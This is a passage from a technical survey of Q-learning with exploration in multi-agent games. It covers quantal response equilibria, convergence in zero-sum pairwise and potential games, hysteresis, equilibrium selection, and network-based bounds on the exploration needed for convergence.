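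As the exploration rates fall to zero, the single QRE approaches one of these equilibria. Leonardos and colleagues therefore suggest lowering exploration slowly enough for learning to keep up. They tried this in 50 runs of the three-learner chain with randomly matched schedules. Some schedules started with high exploration and reduced it to zero, while others started low and rose to a peak before falling to zero. The middle learner ended close to q = 0.5, which gives the outer learners nearly equal payoffs. They leave open which equilibrium this method selects in general.

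In this chain, if the outer learners explore at the same rate, the middle learner's two actions have equal payoffs, so the QRE condition makes q exactly 0.5 at any positive T. If all three rates differ but fall toward zero in proportion, q still tends to 0.5. The outer learners' chance of playing Heads becomes exponentially small, so the middle learner's payoff gap vanishes much faster than its exploration rate.

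The order in which agents stop exploring can change the result. If the middle learner stops first, it changes its strategy until both outer learners play Heads equally often, which happens at q = T₃/(T₁ + T₃). If the third learner explores three times as much as the first, and this ratio holds as their rates fall to zero, q stays at 0.75 and the third learner ends up with 1.5 of the total of 2. The outcome therefore still depends on the exploration schedule, even though exploration makes it independent of where the learners start.

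Exploration also does not necessarily favour the simplest equilibrium. Suppose three players form a ring, and each gains by matching the next player and by not matching the previous one. All playing Heads and all playing Tails are both Nash equilibria. But choosing Heads and Tails with equal probability is a QRE at every T, and the theorem allows only one QRE at each positive T, so agents who all explore always converge to it.

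A QRE at positive T is only an approximate Nash equilibrium. *Beyond Strict Competition* (Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras, 2023) shows that in any game where the agents share the same T and N, no agent at a QRE could gain more than T ln N by switching strategy. With N = 2 actions and T = 0.1, that is about 0.07. Making T ten times smaller shrinks this bound by the same factor, but makes the guaranteed convergence time ten times longer.

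### Zero-sum games that are not built from pairs

The theorem does not cover all zero-sum games. Take the two-player coordination game with stakes a and add a third player who has only one action and receives minus the others' total:

| | Second plays Heads | Second plays Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First plays Heads | a, a, −2a | −a, −a, 2a |
| First plays Tails | −a, −a, 2a | a, a, −2a |

The payoffs now add up to zero in every cell. The third player has nothing to learn, and the first two face the same payoffs as before, so they still need T of at least a to reach the same resting point from every start. Adding a third player in this way turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game without changing how the original two learn. Any behavior that two learners can show in a general game, including chaos, can therefore also occur in a three-player zero-sum game.

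This game is not pairwise, because the third player's payoff depends on whether the other two match. If that payoff came from a separate game with each of them, it would have the same sum over the two matching cells as over the two mismatching cells, but the sums are −4a and 4a, respectively. The payoff term in the proof no longer cancels. Measured from even play, it equals 2a·m₁m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the first two players' leans, and it is positive when they lean in the same direction.

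No single value of the payoff correlation c describes this game either, because c is 1 between the two coordinating players and −1 between each of them and the third.

The theorem's guarantee can fail in pairwise games that are not zero-sum, as the coordination game shows. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (2024) describes an earlier result on pairwise games with three teams, where teammates play coordination games with each other and zero-sum games with members of other teams. Finding a Nash equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard, which means that researchers expect no efficient method to exist. In general three-player zero-sum games, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard. If the theorem's guarantee held in those games, simulating Q-learning at a low T would find approximate equilibria efficiently, so there is probably no equally strong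 guarantee for them.

Part of the theorem carries over to games that move between states. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) works backwards from the last stage to show that the QRE is still unique if the number of stages is fixed. Without a final stage, equilibria can be hard to find even when the interactions are pairwise and zero-sum. *Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) proves this for a weaker kind of approximate equilibrium, in which a shared signal may coordinate the players and strategies depend only on the current state. This hardness result holds even for three players linked in a triangle or four in a chain.

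### Games that are nearly zero-sum

Real payoffs rarely add up to exactly zero, and even small departures from zero can stop learning from converging. In *Beyond Strict Competition*, Hussain and colleagues show that the agents still stay within a certain distance of the equilibrium of a nearby zero-sum game. They compare two games by how much an agent gains from switching strategies while the others keep theirs. The distance δ between the games is the largest difference in this gain, over all agents and all strategies.

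Suppose a game is within δ of a zero-sum pairwise game whose QRE is x*. In the equation for dD/dt, the different payoffs can add at most δ for each agent. With equal weights, the total distance D to x* then satisfies

dD/dt ≤ pδ − T_min·D

D falls whenever it is above pδ/T_min, so it can't stay above that value in the long run. This bound is tighter if the game is closer to zero-sum or the agents explore more, and looser if there are more agents. It holds from any starting point, but the agents may settle anywhere within it or keep moving.

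Hussain and colleagues tested this on a chain of three agents with two actions each, at T = 0.75. They altered the payoffs of a zero-sum game to make five nearby games. In all five, the strategies settled close to the original QRE, though further away as δ rose from 0.75 to 2. When they added new noise to the payoffs every 50 steps, the strategies never settled but stayed near the QRE. They also ran 100 altered games on a network of ten agents for a million steps each, and the final strategies were within a limited range around the QRE.

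The agents stayed much closer to the QRE than the theorem guarantees. For three agents with δ = 0.75 and T = 0.75, the limit on D is 3. If the QRE were even play, this limit would allow all three agents to play one action about 96% of the time. The limit is also loose for the two-player coordination game with a = 1. The nearest zero-sum game gives both players zero payoff, so δ = 2 and the limit is 4/T. At T = 0.5 the limit is 8, but the agents settle at a distance of about 2.5 from even play. At T = 1.5 they reach even play exactly, but the limit is still about 2.7.

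Applying the theorem to a pairwise game first requires finding a zero-sum game close to it. The rewriting by Cai and colleagues turns this search into a quadratic optimisation problem with linear constraints, which standard methods solve efficiently. Hussain and colleagues did this for a conflict network, in which three agents compete but value winning differently, and found a zero-sum game at most 7.2 away. In their simulations, the agents stayed closer to that game's QRE as T increased. The theorem limits their distance from the QRE to 21.6/T, so guaranteeing a distance below 1 would require T above 21.6, about three times the largest payoff in the game. With that much exploration, the agents would choose almost at random.

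## Coordination games: learning settles, but the outcome depends on the start

Exploring agents also converge in coordination games, because changes in their strategies keep increasing one shared function until they reach one of its local maxima. In zero-sum games built from pairs, agents converge because their distance from the only QRE keeps shrinking. That argument fails for coordination games, which can have several QREs.

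### Potential games

In a potential game, there is a single function φ of the outcome such that whenever one player switches action, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as φ. If all players have identical payoffs, φ is the common payoff. In a weighted potential game, player k's payoff changes by wₖ times as much as φ, where wₖ is a positive constant. Leonardos and Piliouras show that every coordination game with two players and two actions is a weighted potential game.

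A higher φ does not always mean higher payoffs. In the first stag hunt above, where each hunter gets 4 if both hunt stag, φ is 1 if both hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare and 0 if they differ. A hunter who switches from hare to stag gains 1 if the other hunts stag and loses 2 if the other hunts hare, which matches the changes in φ. So φ is highest when both hunt hare, although both would get higher payoffs if they both hunted stag.

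A potential game can have a negative payoff correlation c. One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which the players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Its c is about −0.69.

### Why learning settles

Let Φ(x) be the expected value of φ when the agents play the mixed strategies x, and let H(xₖ) be the entropy of agent k's strategy. The function that the strategies climb is

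F(x) = Φ(x) + Σₖ TₖH(xₖ)

With identical payoffs and equal exploration rates, this is the common payoff plus T times the total entropy. (In a weighted potential game, Tₖ/wₖ replaces Tₖ.)

To see why F rises, write gₖᵢ = uₖᵢ − Tₖ ln xₖᵢ, which is the payoff of action i plus a bonus that grows as the action becomes rarer. The Q-learning dynamics then take the short form

dxₖᵢ/dt = xₖᵢ(gₖᵢ − ḡₖ)

where ḡₖ is the average of gₖᵢ over agent k's own strategy. The slope of F with respect to xₖᵢ is gₖᵢ minus Tₖ, and Tₖ is the same for all of the agent's actions. Multiplying each slope by the speed of xₖᵢ and adding up gives

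dF/dt = Σₖ Σᵢ xₖᵢ(gₖᵢ − ḡₖ)²

For each agent, the inner sum is the variance of gₖᵢ across its actions. Variances can't be negative, so F never falls. It stops rising only when each agent's gₖᵢ is the same for all its actions, and solving that condition for xₖᵢ gives the softmax formula of a QRE.

F can't rise forever, because payoffs and entropy both have upper limits. Cycles and chaos are impossible, because the strategies would have to return to a lower value of F. Leonardos and Piliouras conclude that the strategies converge to a connected set of QREs, which is normally a single point because QREs are normally isolated. The result holds for any number of players and actions, and the agents may explore at different rates as long as each rate is positive and constant.

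The critical exploration rate in a potential game therefore determines only whether the outcome depends on the start. This is consistent with what Chan and colleagues observed in large random coordination games. Hussain and colleagues present convergence in weighted potential games as a special case of their theorem on monotone games. But that theorem guarantees a unique QRE, so it can't cover potential games with several QREs, such as the Heads and Tails game at low T.

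### Payoffs create many peaks, entropy only one

If all agents but one hold their strategies fixed, Φ changes linearly as the remaining agent shifts probability from one action to another. That agent can therefore always maximize Φ with a pure strategy. As a result, Φ has a local maximum at every pure outcome where any switch by a single agent would lower it.

A game can have many such outcomes. Suppose p players have N actions each, and each outcome's common payoff is an independent random number. An outcome is a peak if its payoff is higher than that of all p(N−1) outcomes that one player could reach by switching actions. The probability of this is 1/(p(N−1)+1). Since there are Nᵖ outcomes, the average number of peaks is Nᵖ/(p(N−1)+1). With ten actions each, that is about 5 for two players and about 36 for three.

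Entropy has only one peak, at even play. When T is low, F has a peak close to each peak of Φ, moved slightly inwards because entropy rises steeply away from pure strategies. As T increases, these peaks disappear until only one is left. Wang compares the curvatures of the two parts of F. Entropy bends downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction, so F has a single peak once T times that amount exceeds the largest upward bend in the payoffs. In the two-player game of Heads and Tails, this happens at exactly T = a.

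### A three-player example

Suppose three players each choose A or B and all receive the same payoff, which depends on how many of them choose A:

| Players choosing A | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each player | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Everyone choosing A and everyone choosing B are both Nash equilibria. The first is better, but A is the riskier choice. Against two partners who each choose by tossing a fair coin, the average payoff is 1.5 for A and 1.75 for B.

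If both partners choose A with probability x, the advantage of A over B is 7x² − 2x − 1. All three players must have the same x at any QRE of this game, so the resting points are the solutions of

T ln(x/(1−x)) = 7x² − 2x − 1

| T | Probability of A for each player | Type of resting point | Average payoff | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.095 | Stable | 2.69 | 3.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.572 | Unstable | 1.61 | 2.64 |
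| 0.5 | 0.9997 | Stable | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 0.43 | Stable | 1.71 | 5.81 |

At T = 0.5 there are two stable outcomes, one where the players almost always choose A and one where they almost always choose B. If the players all start with the same probability of choosing A, they reach the A outcome when that probability is above 0.572 and the B outcome when it is below. Players who start at 0.5 therefore end up at the B outcome, even though F is higher at the A outcome, because they would have to pass through lower values of F to reach A.

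At T = 2 every start leads to the same resting point, but the players choose almost at random and earn less than they do at either stable outcome for T = 0.5. The critical exploration rate is about 1.36. As T rises to this value, the stable outcome near A moves down to x ≈ 0.83, where it meets the unstable one and both vanish.

### Raising exploration and lowering it again

Suppose the three players have settled near all A at T = 0.5 and then slowly raise their exploration. Their probability of choosing A declines gradually to 0.83, then drops to 0.35 once T passes 1.36. If they then lower T back to 0.5, they follow the remaining resting point down to a 0.095 probability of choosing A and earn 2.69 each instead of 4.

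This dependence on past values of T is called hysteresis. Temporarily increasing exploration can also move agents to an outcome with a higher total payoff. Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2017), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, give an example in which agent 1 receives 10 if both agents choose A and 5 if both choose B, while agent 2 receives 2 and 4, respectively. Both receive nothing if their choices differ. With T₁ = 1 and T₂ = 2, the agents can rest near B, where they choose A with probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.14. If agent 1 raises T₁ above about 1.5, this resting point disappears. When T₁ returns to 1, agent 1 chooses A with probability 0.997.

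Yang and colleagues propose such temporary changes as a way for a designer to improve a system without a permanent intervention, since the benefit remains after the change is reversed. In this example, the total average payoff rises from about 7.4 to 8.7. But only agent 1 benefits, with its payoff rising from 4.2 to 7.3 while agent 2's falls from 3.3 to 1.5.

Leonardos and Piliouras found the same effect in their stag hunt and battle of the sexes, and in a third game, Pareto coordination:

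| Game | Both choose A | Both choose B | Players differ | Result after exploration ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto coordination | 1, 1 | 1.5, 1.8 | 0 each | B, which is better for both |
| Stag hunt (A is stag) | 3, 3 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0 for stag, 2 for hare | B, which is worse for both |
| Battle of the sexes | 1.5, 1 | 1, 2 | 0 each | A or B, depending on who explores more and when |

They explain these results by mapping the QREs for all combinations of exploration rates. In Pareto coordination and the stag hunt, both players prefer B against a partner who chooses A and B equally often. The QREs therefore form two separate regions, one near where both players choose A, and another that contains both the point where they choose B and the point where they choose A and B equally often. Enough exploration moves the players out of the region near A, and they stay in the other region when exploration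 falls again. If both players in the stag hunt explore equally, the QRE near both hunting stag disappears when their exploration rate T reaches about 0.36.

In the battle of the sexes, the two players prefer different actions when their partner plays both actions equally often. The QREs now form a single connected region, so exploration can take the players from A towards B and back.

The gain or loss from exploration has no upper limit. Leonardos and Piliouras prove this with a game that pays each player 2M if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. A player who chooses B against A gets 2M − 1, and one who chooses A against B gets 0. Players who start near A and explore enough end at B and get 2 instead of 2M. If choosing A against B pays 1.5 instead of 0, exploration moves players who start near B to A.

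M can be arbitrarily large because it doesn't affect learning. If the partner chooses A, choosing A gives the player a payoff 1 higher than choosing B, whatever M is.

### Which equilibrium a slow reduction selects

If agents start with enough exploration to have a single resting point and then reduce exploration slowly, their initial strategies no longer matter. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (Zhang, 2016) shows that in almost every game, one continuous path of QREs leads from even play to a single Nash equilibrium as T falls to zero. This extends a result McKelvey and Palfrey proved for softmax. The exceptions include perfectly balanced games such as Heads and Tails, where the path splits.

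In symmetric coordination games with two players and two actions, the path leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. Turocy's *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) extended this claim to all coordination games of that size. But Zhang (2012), in *Evolutionary games and equilibrium selection*, found a mistake in the proof, which works only if both players prefer the same action against a partner who plays each action with equal probability. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016), in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*, confirm that the path need not lead to the risk-dominant equilibrium.

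For example, suppose agent 1 receives 9 if both choose A and 4 if both choose B, while agent 2 receives 1 and 3. Both receive nothing if their choices differ. In games like this, the risk-dominant outcome is the one with the larger product of payoffs, which is B (4 × 3 = 12, against 9 × 1 = 9). But if both agents explore at the same rate and slowly reduce it, they end at A. Agent 1 has larger payoffs, so it leans strongly towards A while agent 2 still chooses almost evenly between the two. When the exploration rate T is 2, agent 1 chooses A with probability 0.81 and agent 2 with probability 0.53.

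Multiplying agent 2's payoffs by ten makes the path lead to B, which is risk-dominant either way. Dividing agent 2's exploration rate by ten has the same effect. So when agents explore at different rates, the one that explores less has more influence over which equilibrium they reach.

Even with identical payoffs and equal rates, the path can miss the best outcome. In the three-player example it leads to all B, which pays 3, although all A pays 4. Zhang's thesis gives a two-player example with three actions, in which both players always receive the amount shown:

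| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| First plays 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| First plays 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

All three matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. Action 3 has the highest expected payoff against uniformly random play, so the players choose it most often at high T. But action 2 has a higher payoff than action 1 against action 3, so it becomes more likely as T falls. By T = 1.5, its probability is about 0.50, compared with 0.39 for action 3. The path ends at joint action 2, where the players get 5 instead of 6.

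An action that no sensible player would choose can also change the result. In one symmetric game, Zhang starts with two actions that pay 5 each for joint A and 4 each for joint B, and the path leads to A. It leads to B after the addition of a third action that is always worse than B. At high T the players still choose the bad action about a third of the time, and B earns 7 against it while A earns nothing. Zhang proves that adding one such action can steer the path to any strict symmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game. (An equilibrium is strict if every switch by a single player lowers that player's payoff.)

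In a symmetric two-player coordination game, if an action is the best reply whenever the partner chooses it at least as often as any other action, the path leads to both players choosing it. Many games have no such action.

A more precise rule exists for agents who use a logarithmic penalty on rare actions instead of softmax. In two-player games where the players receive nothing unless they choose matching actions, the path leads to the outcome with the largest sum of the square roots of the two payoffs. Zhang and Hofbauer showed this for two actions, and *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* (Dong and Zhang, 2026) extends it to any number of actions.

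With three players the rule can fail. In an example by Dong and Zhang, matching on A gives the players payoffs of 16, 1 and 1, and matching on B gives them 4.41 each. The square roots sum to 6 for A and 6.3 for B, yet the path leads to A. They derive a different formula that works for any number of players, but their method doesn't give a comparable rule for softmax.

Real learners may also be unable to follow the path. *Sample-based Approximation of Nash in Large Many-Player Games via Gradient Descent* (2021) points out that the path can bend back, so agents must raise T for a while to stay on it. Agents who only lower T leave the path at such a bend. In a potential game they then climb to another peak of F, which may lead to a different equilibrium.

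Leonardos and Piliouras tested temporary exploration in potential games with two agents and ten actions each, using 100 starting points near different pure outcomes. In one game with random payoffs of up to 10, the runs first settled at different outcomes. The agents chose all their actions almost equally often as exploration peaked, and every run then reached the best outcome as exploration fell. When one agent explored less in the same game, every run ended at a value of about 9.56, including those that started close to the best outcome.

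## How much exploration guarantees convergence in any game

Most games are neither potential games nor zero-sum games built from pairs, so the two earlier convergence proofs don't cover them. With enough exploration, learning still converges to the same QRE from every starting point in any finite game, and several papers calculate a sufficient rate. These rates are worst-case bounds, so the critical exploration rate in a particular game may be far lower.

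### The influence bound

The most general result comes from Hussain and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on monotone games. It uses a single number, the influence bound δ, which is the most that one opponent's change of action can alter the payoff of any action. In a game with p players, the Q-learning dynamics converge to a unique QRE if every agent's exploration rate satisfies

T > δ(p−1)

In the three-player game of the previous section, a player who chooses A gets 4 if both partners also choose A, and 0 if one of them switches to B. No other single switch changes a payoff by more, so δ = 4 and the bound is 8, but the actual critical rate is about 1.36. At T = 8, each player chooses A about 49% of the time.

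The guarantee always requires this much exploration when a single opponent can change a payoff across its whole range. The log-odds of choosing one action over another equal the payoff gap divided by T, so above the bound the odds are at most e^(1/(p−1)) to 1. With 11 players, that is about 1.1 to 1.

Exploring enough to guarantee convergence lowers an agent's payoff much less when its own choice matters more than its opponents' choices. A fixed advantage for one action doesn't increase δ, because no opponent can change it. If one action always yields a payoff 10 higher than another and δ(p−1) is 2, agents with T = 2.5 meet the condition and still choose the better action about 55 times as often as the other.

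### The argument from monotone games

A game is monotone if, for any two sets of strategies x and y,

Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ)·[uₖ(x) − uₖ(y)] ≤ 0

When agents move from y to x, the actions they move towards then tend to lose value compared with the ones they leave, as when drivers switch to a faster road and slow it down. The game is strictly monotone if the sum is negative whenever x and y differ.

A strictly monotone game can't have two equilibria. If x and y were both equilibria, no agent could gain by switching from xₖ to yₖ at x, or from yₖ to xₖ at y. Each agent's term in the sum would then be zero or positive, which contradicts strict monotonicity.

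Coordination games work the opposite way, since an action becomes more attractive as others adopt it. But a QRE is a Nash equilibrium of the game modified by the entropy bonus described earlier, which makes an action less attractive the more an agent uses it. Hussain and colleagues use a theorem by Emerson Melo to show that the modified game is strictly monotone when T exceeds δ(p−1). They also prove that the replicator equation brings strategies steadily closer to the equilibrium of any strictly monotone game, and the Q-learning dynamics are the replicator equation for the modified game.

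The earlier equation for the distance D to a QRE shows where δ(p−1) comes from. Let ξₖ = Σᵢ |xₖᵢ − x*ₖᵢ| be the total difference between agent k's current probabilities and those at the QRE. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, exploration reduces agent k's distance at a rate of at least Tξₖ². The other agents' deviations change the payoff of each of k's actions by at most δ times the sum of their ξ values, so the payoff term is at most δξₖ Σ ξₗ, summed over the opponents l. Adding up over all agents, and using the fact that ξₖξₗ is at most (ξₖ² + ξₗ²)/2, gives

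d/dt Σₖ D(x*ₖ‖xₖ) ≤ −[T − δ(p−1)] Σₖ ξₖ²

The total distance therefore falls whenever T > δ(p−1). The factor is p−1 because, in the worst case, all of an agent's opponents push it in the same direction.

This estimate of the payoff term is twice as large as necessary. An agent that moves 0.1 of probability from one action to another has ξ = 0.2 but changes an opponent's expected payoff by at most 0.1δ. With this correction, the same proof shows that T > δ(p−1)/2 guarantees convergence in every game. For the three-player example, the bound falls from 8 to 4, which is still about three times the critical rate.

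### Counting links instead of agents

The influence bound grows with the number of players even if most of them never interact. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, replace p−1 by properties of the network. They prove that learning converges to a unique QRE in a pairwise game if all agents meet any one of three conditions:

- **Influence per link:** each agent's T exceeds its own influence bound times its number of neighbours.
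- **Neighbour bound:** T exceeds σ/2 times the largest number of neighbours that any agent has.
- **Spectral bound:** T exceeds σ/2 times the spectral radius ρ of the network, if every link carries the same two-player game.

The number σ measures how much the interests of linked agents coincide. Each link has a table that gives the sum of the two agents' payoffs in each outcome, and σ is the largest norm of these tables. A table's norm is the largest factor by which multiplying by the table can scale a vector's length. If the payoffs on every link add up to zero, σ is zero and any positive T guarantees convergence, which agrees with the result for zero-sum games built from pairs.

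The spectral radius ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which agents are linked. It measures how strongly a change can build up as it passes back and forth along the links. Its value lies between the average and the largest number of neighbours per agent.

Suppose every link carries the game of Heads and Tails with stake a. The critical exploration rate is then exactly aρ. This is because small deviations from even play can grow at a rate of up to aρ − T when T is below aρ, and even play is the only resting point once T reaches aρ. Three network shapes with 15 agents compare as follows.

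| Network | Most neighbours | ρ | Influence bound δ(p−1) | Neighbour bound | Spectral bound | Critical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair linked | 14 | 14 | 28a | 28a | 28a | 14a |
| Star (one hub linked to all others) | 14 | 3.7 | 28a | 28a | 7.5a | 3.7a |
| Ring | 2 | 2 | 28a | 4a | 4a | 2a |

A ring of a million agents needs no more exploration than a ring of 15. In the star, the influence-per-link condition requires an exploration rate of 28a for the hub and only 2a for every other agent.

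*Stability of Multi-Agent Learning* (Hussain, Leonte and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2024 paper, contained only the neighbour bound, which is the same for a star as for a fully linked network. In its simulations, however, the exploration needed grew more slowly with the number of agents in the star. Hussain and colleagues conjectured that a bound based on the spectral radius would explain this, and the 2024 paper proves one.

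Both papers report the lowest exploration rate at which runs from ten different starts all settled. The tests used two variants of rock-paper-scissors, named after Lloyd Shapley and Yuzuru Sato, in which learners can keep cycling or behave chaotically. The rate stayed the same as agents were added to a ring, but rose in proportion to the number of agents when every pair was linked. It rose more slowly in the Sato game, which is almost zero-sum (σ is at most 0.05, compared with 2 in the Shapley game).

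### Sparse random networks

The designer of a robot swarm may control how many links there are, for example through the robots' communication range, without choosing each one. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, therefore study networks in which each pair of agents is linked with probability q, independently of the others. Every link carries the same two-player game. Learning converges to a unique QRE if T > σρ, and with probability at least 1 − ε the spectral radius satisfies

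ρ ≤ (p−1)q + √(2(p−1)q(1−q) ln(2p/ε)) + ⅔ ln(2p/ε)

The first term is the expected number of links per agent. The other two allow for chance variation and grow no faster than the logarithm of p if the first term is fixed. With five links per agent on average and ε = 0.05, the limit on ρ is about 19 for 100 agents and 25 for 10,000. If every pair were linked, ρ would be 99 for 100 agents and 9,999 for 10,000.

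The paper's main theorem omits the factor σ, but the lemma behind it includes it. The lemma also requires twice as much exploration as the 2024 spectral bound, because its proof treats the two roles on each link separately. The 2024 bound's smaller requirement is still valid, since swapping the two roles doesn't change the norm that defines σ.

Leonte and colleagues ran 50 simulations at each setting, with 4,000 learning steps per run. In the Sato game with q = 0.05, a T below 2 was enough for convergence even with more than 150 agents. With q = 0.75, learning could fail to converge with as few as 25 agents. Each agent in the smaller group has 18 links on average, compared with about 7 in the larger group.

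The payoffs probably account for only part of this difference. The simulations used a learning rate of α = 0.1. With steps that large, a learner near even play needs T above about 0.13ρ to converge, even in exact rock-paper-scissors, where the smooth dynamics converge at any positive T. This threshold is about 2.4 in a typical network of 25 agents with q = 0.75, and about 1.1 in one of 150 agents with q = 0.05. Sparse links therefore also lower the T that large steps require, for a reason the theorem doesn't cover.

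The results extend to networks made up of communities, where the leading term becomes the largest expected number of links in any community. In 1,024 simulated runs with 200 agents in five communities, strategies in the less connected communities varied less at the end. Leonte and colleagues suggest that agents in these communities could explore less than the rest without disturbing convergence.

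### Wang's constant of two

The 2024 bounds are twice the critical rate for coordinating agents on a ring or a fully connected network. Wang removes a similar factor of two by estimating more exactly how strongly softmax responds to payoffs.

Suppose the payoff gap between an agent's two actions widens by a small amount g, with one payoff rising by g/2 and the other falling by g/2. Under softmax, the probability of the better action rises from x by x(1−x)g/T, which is at most g/(4T). The strategy therefore moves at most 1/(2T) times as far as the payoffs do. Wang shows that this limit, half the older estimate of 1/T, holds for any number of actions, and that an agent reaches it when it splits its choices evenly between two of them.

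In a pairwise game, a change in the agents' strategies changes their payoffs, which changes their strategies again. Let ‖W‖ be the most by which the payoffs can magnify a change in strategies. One trip around this loop multiplies the change by at most ‖W‖/(2T), so it dies out if

‖W‖/T < 2

The older estimate required ‖W‖/T < 1, which meant twice as much exploration. The constant 2 doesn't get worse as agents are added, although ‖W‖ may grow.

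Wang also leaves out of ‖W‖ anything that can't affect learning. Raising the payoffs of all of an agent's actions by the same amount doesn't change its choices, and some changes in strategy are impossible because probabilities must add up to one. This correction can matter as much as the factor of two. In the version of the Shapley game that Leonte and colleagues simulated, σ is 2, but it would be about 1.06 without changes that raise all payoffs equally.

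If all agents have the same T, the same estimate also works for the Q-learning dynamics, which the theorem does not cover. The distance between any two runs, measured in logarithms of the action probabilities, shrinks at a rate of at least T − ‖W‖/2, so every run converges to the same QRE.

‖W‖ depends on the signs of the influences between agents, so influences from different agents can partly cancel. Wang constructs a system of 64 interacting two-action populations with both positive and negative influences. The condition on ‖W‖ guarantees convergence for T above 0.5, while a standard test that adds up the sizes of all the influences guarantees it only for T above 4. Such cancellation is also common in large random games, whose typical thresholds are much lower than the worst case.

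### Aligned and opposed payoffs

Suppose each of p agents plays Heads and Tails with every other agent, earning a for each match and losing a for each mismatch. The log-odds of agent k follow

dzₖ/dt = 2a Σₗ tanh(zₗ/2) − T·zₖ

where the sum runs over the other agents. Near even play, a lean shared by everyone grows at rate a(p−1) − T. Even play is therefore unstable when T is below a(p−1).

Above that rate no other resting point exists. If the strongest lean of any agent were m, the payoffs could support a lean of at most tanh(a(p−1)m/T), which is smaller than m. This is also a potential game, so learning always settles, and the critical exploration rate is exactly a(p−1). Eleven agents need ten times as much exploration as two. (The increase comes from adding up the stakes. If agents received the average payoff over their partners instead of the total, the critical rate would be a for any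 number of agents.)

When one opponent switches, a payoff changes by 2a, so the influence bound requires T > 2a(p−1), twice the critical rate. ‖W‖ is also 2a(p−1), while Wang's condition gives exactly the critical rate, a(p−1).

Any positive T is enough for convergence in matching pennies, but the influence bound is still 2a and Wang's condition is still T > a. Reversing the sign of one player's payoffs turns the coordination game into matching pennies without changing the size of any influence. A correct bound that depends only on those sizes therefore can't be below a in either game.

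The 2024 neighbour and spectral bounds distinguish the two games because σ is calculated from the sum of the two agents' payoffs. The bounds are 2a(p−1) for all-pairs matching and zero for matching pennies. But σ describes each link separately, so it can't show whether the agents' incentives on different links are compatible.

For example, suppose every pair of agents wants to mismatch instead. With two actions and three or more agents, they can't all differ from one another. A shared lean towards one action dies out faster than it would from exploration alone, and only differences between agents can grow, at rate a − T. The critical rate is therefore a, however many agents there are, while the neighbour bound is still 2a(p−1).

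Wang's curvature condition from the previous section gives the right answer here, where the two agents on each link have identical payoffs. It uses the largest eigenvalue of the interaction table instead of the norm, so a large negative eigenvalue, which represents a change that payoffs counteract, doesn't increase the amount of exploration required.

Combining Wang's estimate of the entropy term with the monotone-game argument gives a condition for any finite game. Let κ be the largest possible ratio of Σₖ (xₖ − yₖ)·[uₖ(x) − uₖ(y)] to the squared distance between x and y. κ measures how strongly payoffs can reinforce a joint change in strategies. Exploration contributes at least 2T times the squared distance in the opposite direction, so agents with the same T converge to a unique QRE if T > κ/2. In a monotone game κ is zero or negative, so any positive T is enough.

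Learning can fail to settle in Mismatching Pennies, the last game in the table below. Three agents form a ring, and each responds only to the previous one. An agent earns 1 for playing Heads against Tails, 2 for playing Tails against Heads, and nothing for choosing the same action. When Hussain and colleagues simulated the game, strategies cycled at low exploration rates and reached a fixed point at higher ones.

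| Game | Critical rate | Influence bound | Neighbour bound | Wang's norm condition | κ/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs want to match | a(p−1) | 2a(p−1) | 2a(p−1) | a(p−1) | a(p−1) |
| Matching pennies, two agents | 0 | 2a | 0 | a | 0 |
| All pairs want to mismatch | a | 2a(p−1) | 2a(p−1) | a(p−1) | a |
| Mismatching Pennies, three agents | about 0.36 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

In Mismatching Pennies, the only QRE becomes unstable when the exploration rate T falls below about 0.36, and learning then cycles forever from almost every starting point. The condition based on κ gives a threshold within about 5% of this value, while the influence bound is more than ten times too high.

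Calculating κ requires every agent's full payoffs. In a pairwise game, κ is the largest eigenvalue of a single matrix, but if payoffs depend jointly on three or more agents, finding it requires searching over all pairs of strategy sets. The influence bound is still useful when that search is too hard, or when a designer knows only the maximum effect one agent can have on another.

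## The typical threshold in random competitive games with many players

The bounds in the previous section must hold for the worst game with a given limit on influence, so they are often far higher than an ordinary game requires. In a large random game with uncorrelated payoffs, learning typically settles once T exceeds √(e(p−1)), where e ≈ 2.718 and the unit of T is the typical difference between the expected payoffs of two actions. This threshold grows with the square root of the number of opponents, while the influence bound grows in proportion to the number of opponents. Learning settles with less exploration in random zero-sum games, but it still requires some when there are three or more players.

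### Drawing a game at random

A game with p players and N actions each has Nᵖ outcomes and pNᵖ payoffs. With ten players and ten actions, that is 10¹¹ payoffs, too many to study one by one. Chan and Galla trace the usual solution to the ecologist Robert May, who described large systems by a few statistics of their interactions instead of listing each one. Game theorists drew games at random even earlier. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) traces the idea back at least to Goldberg, Goldman and Newman in 1968 and Dresher in 1970, who derived how many pure Nash equilibria such games have.

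Galla and Farmer applied this approach to Q-learning with two players, and Sanders and colleagues extended it to any number. They draw the payoffs from a normal distribution with these properties:

- Each payoff has mean 0 and variance 1.
- Any two players' payoffs for the same outcome have correlation c, which can lie anywhere between −1/(p−1) and 1.
- Payoffs for different outcomes are independent.

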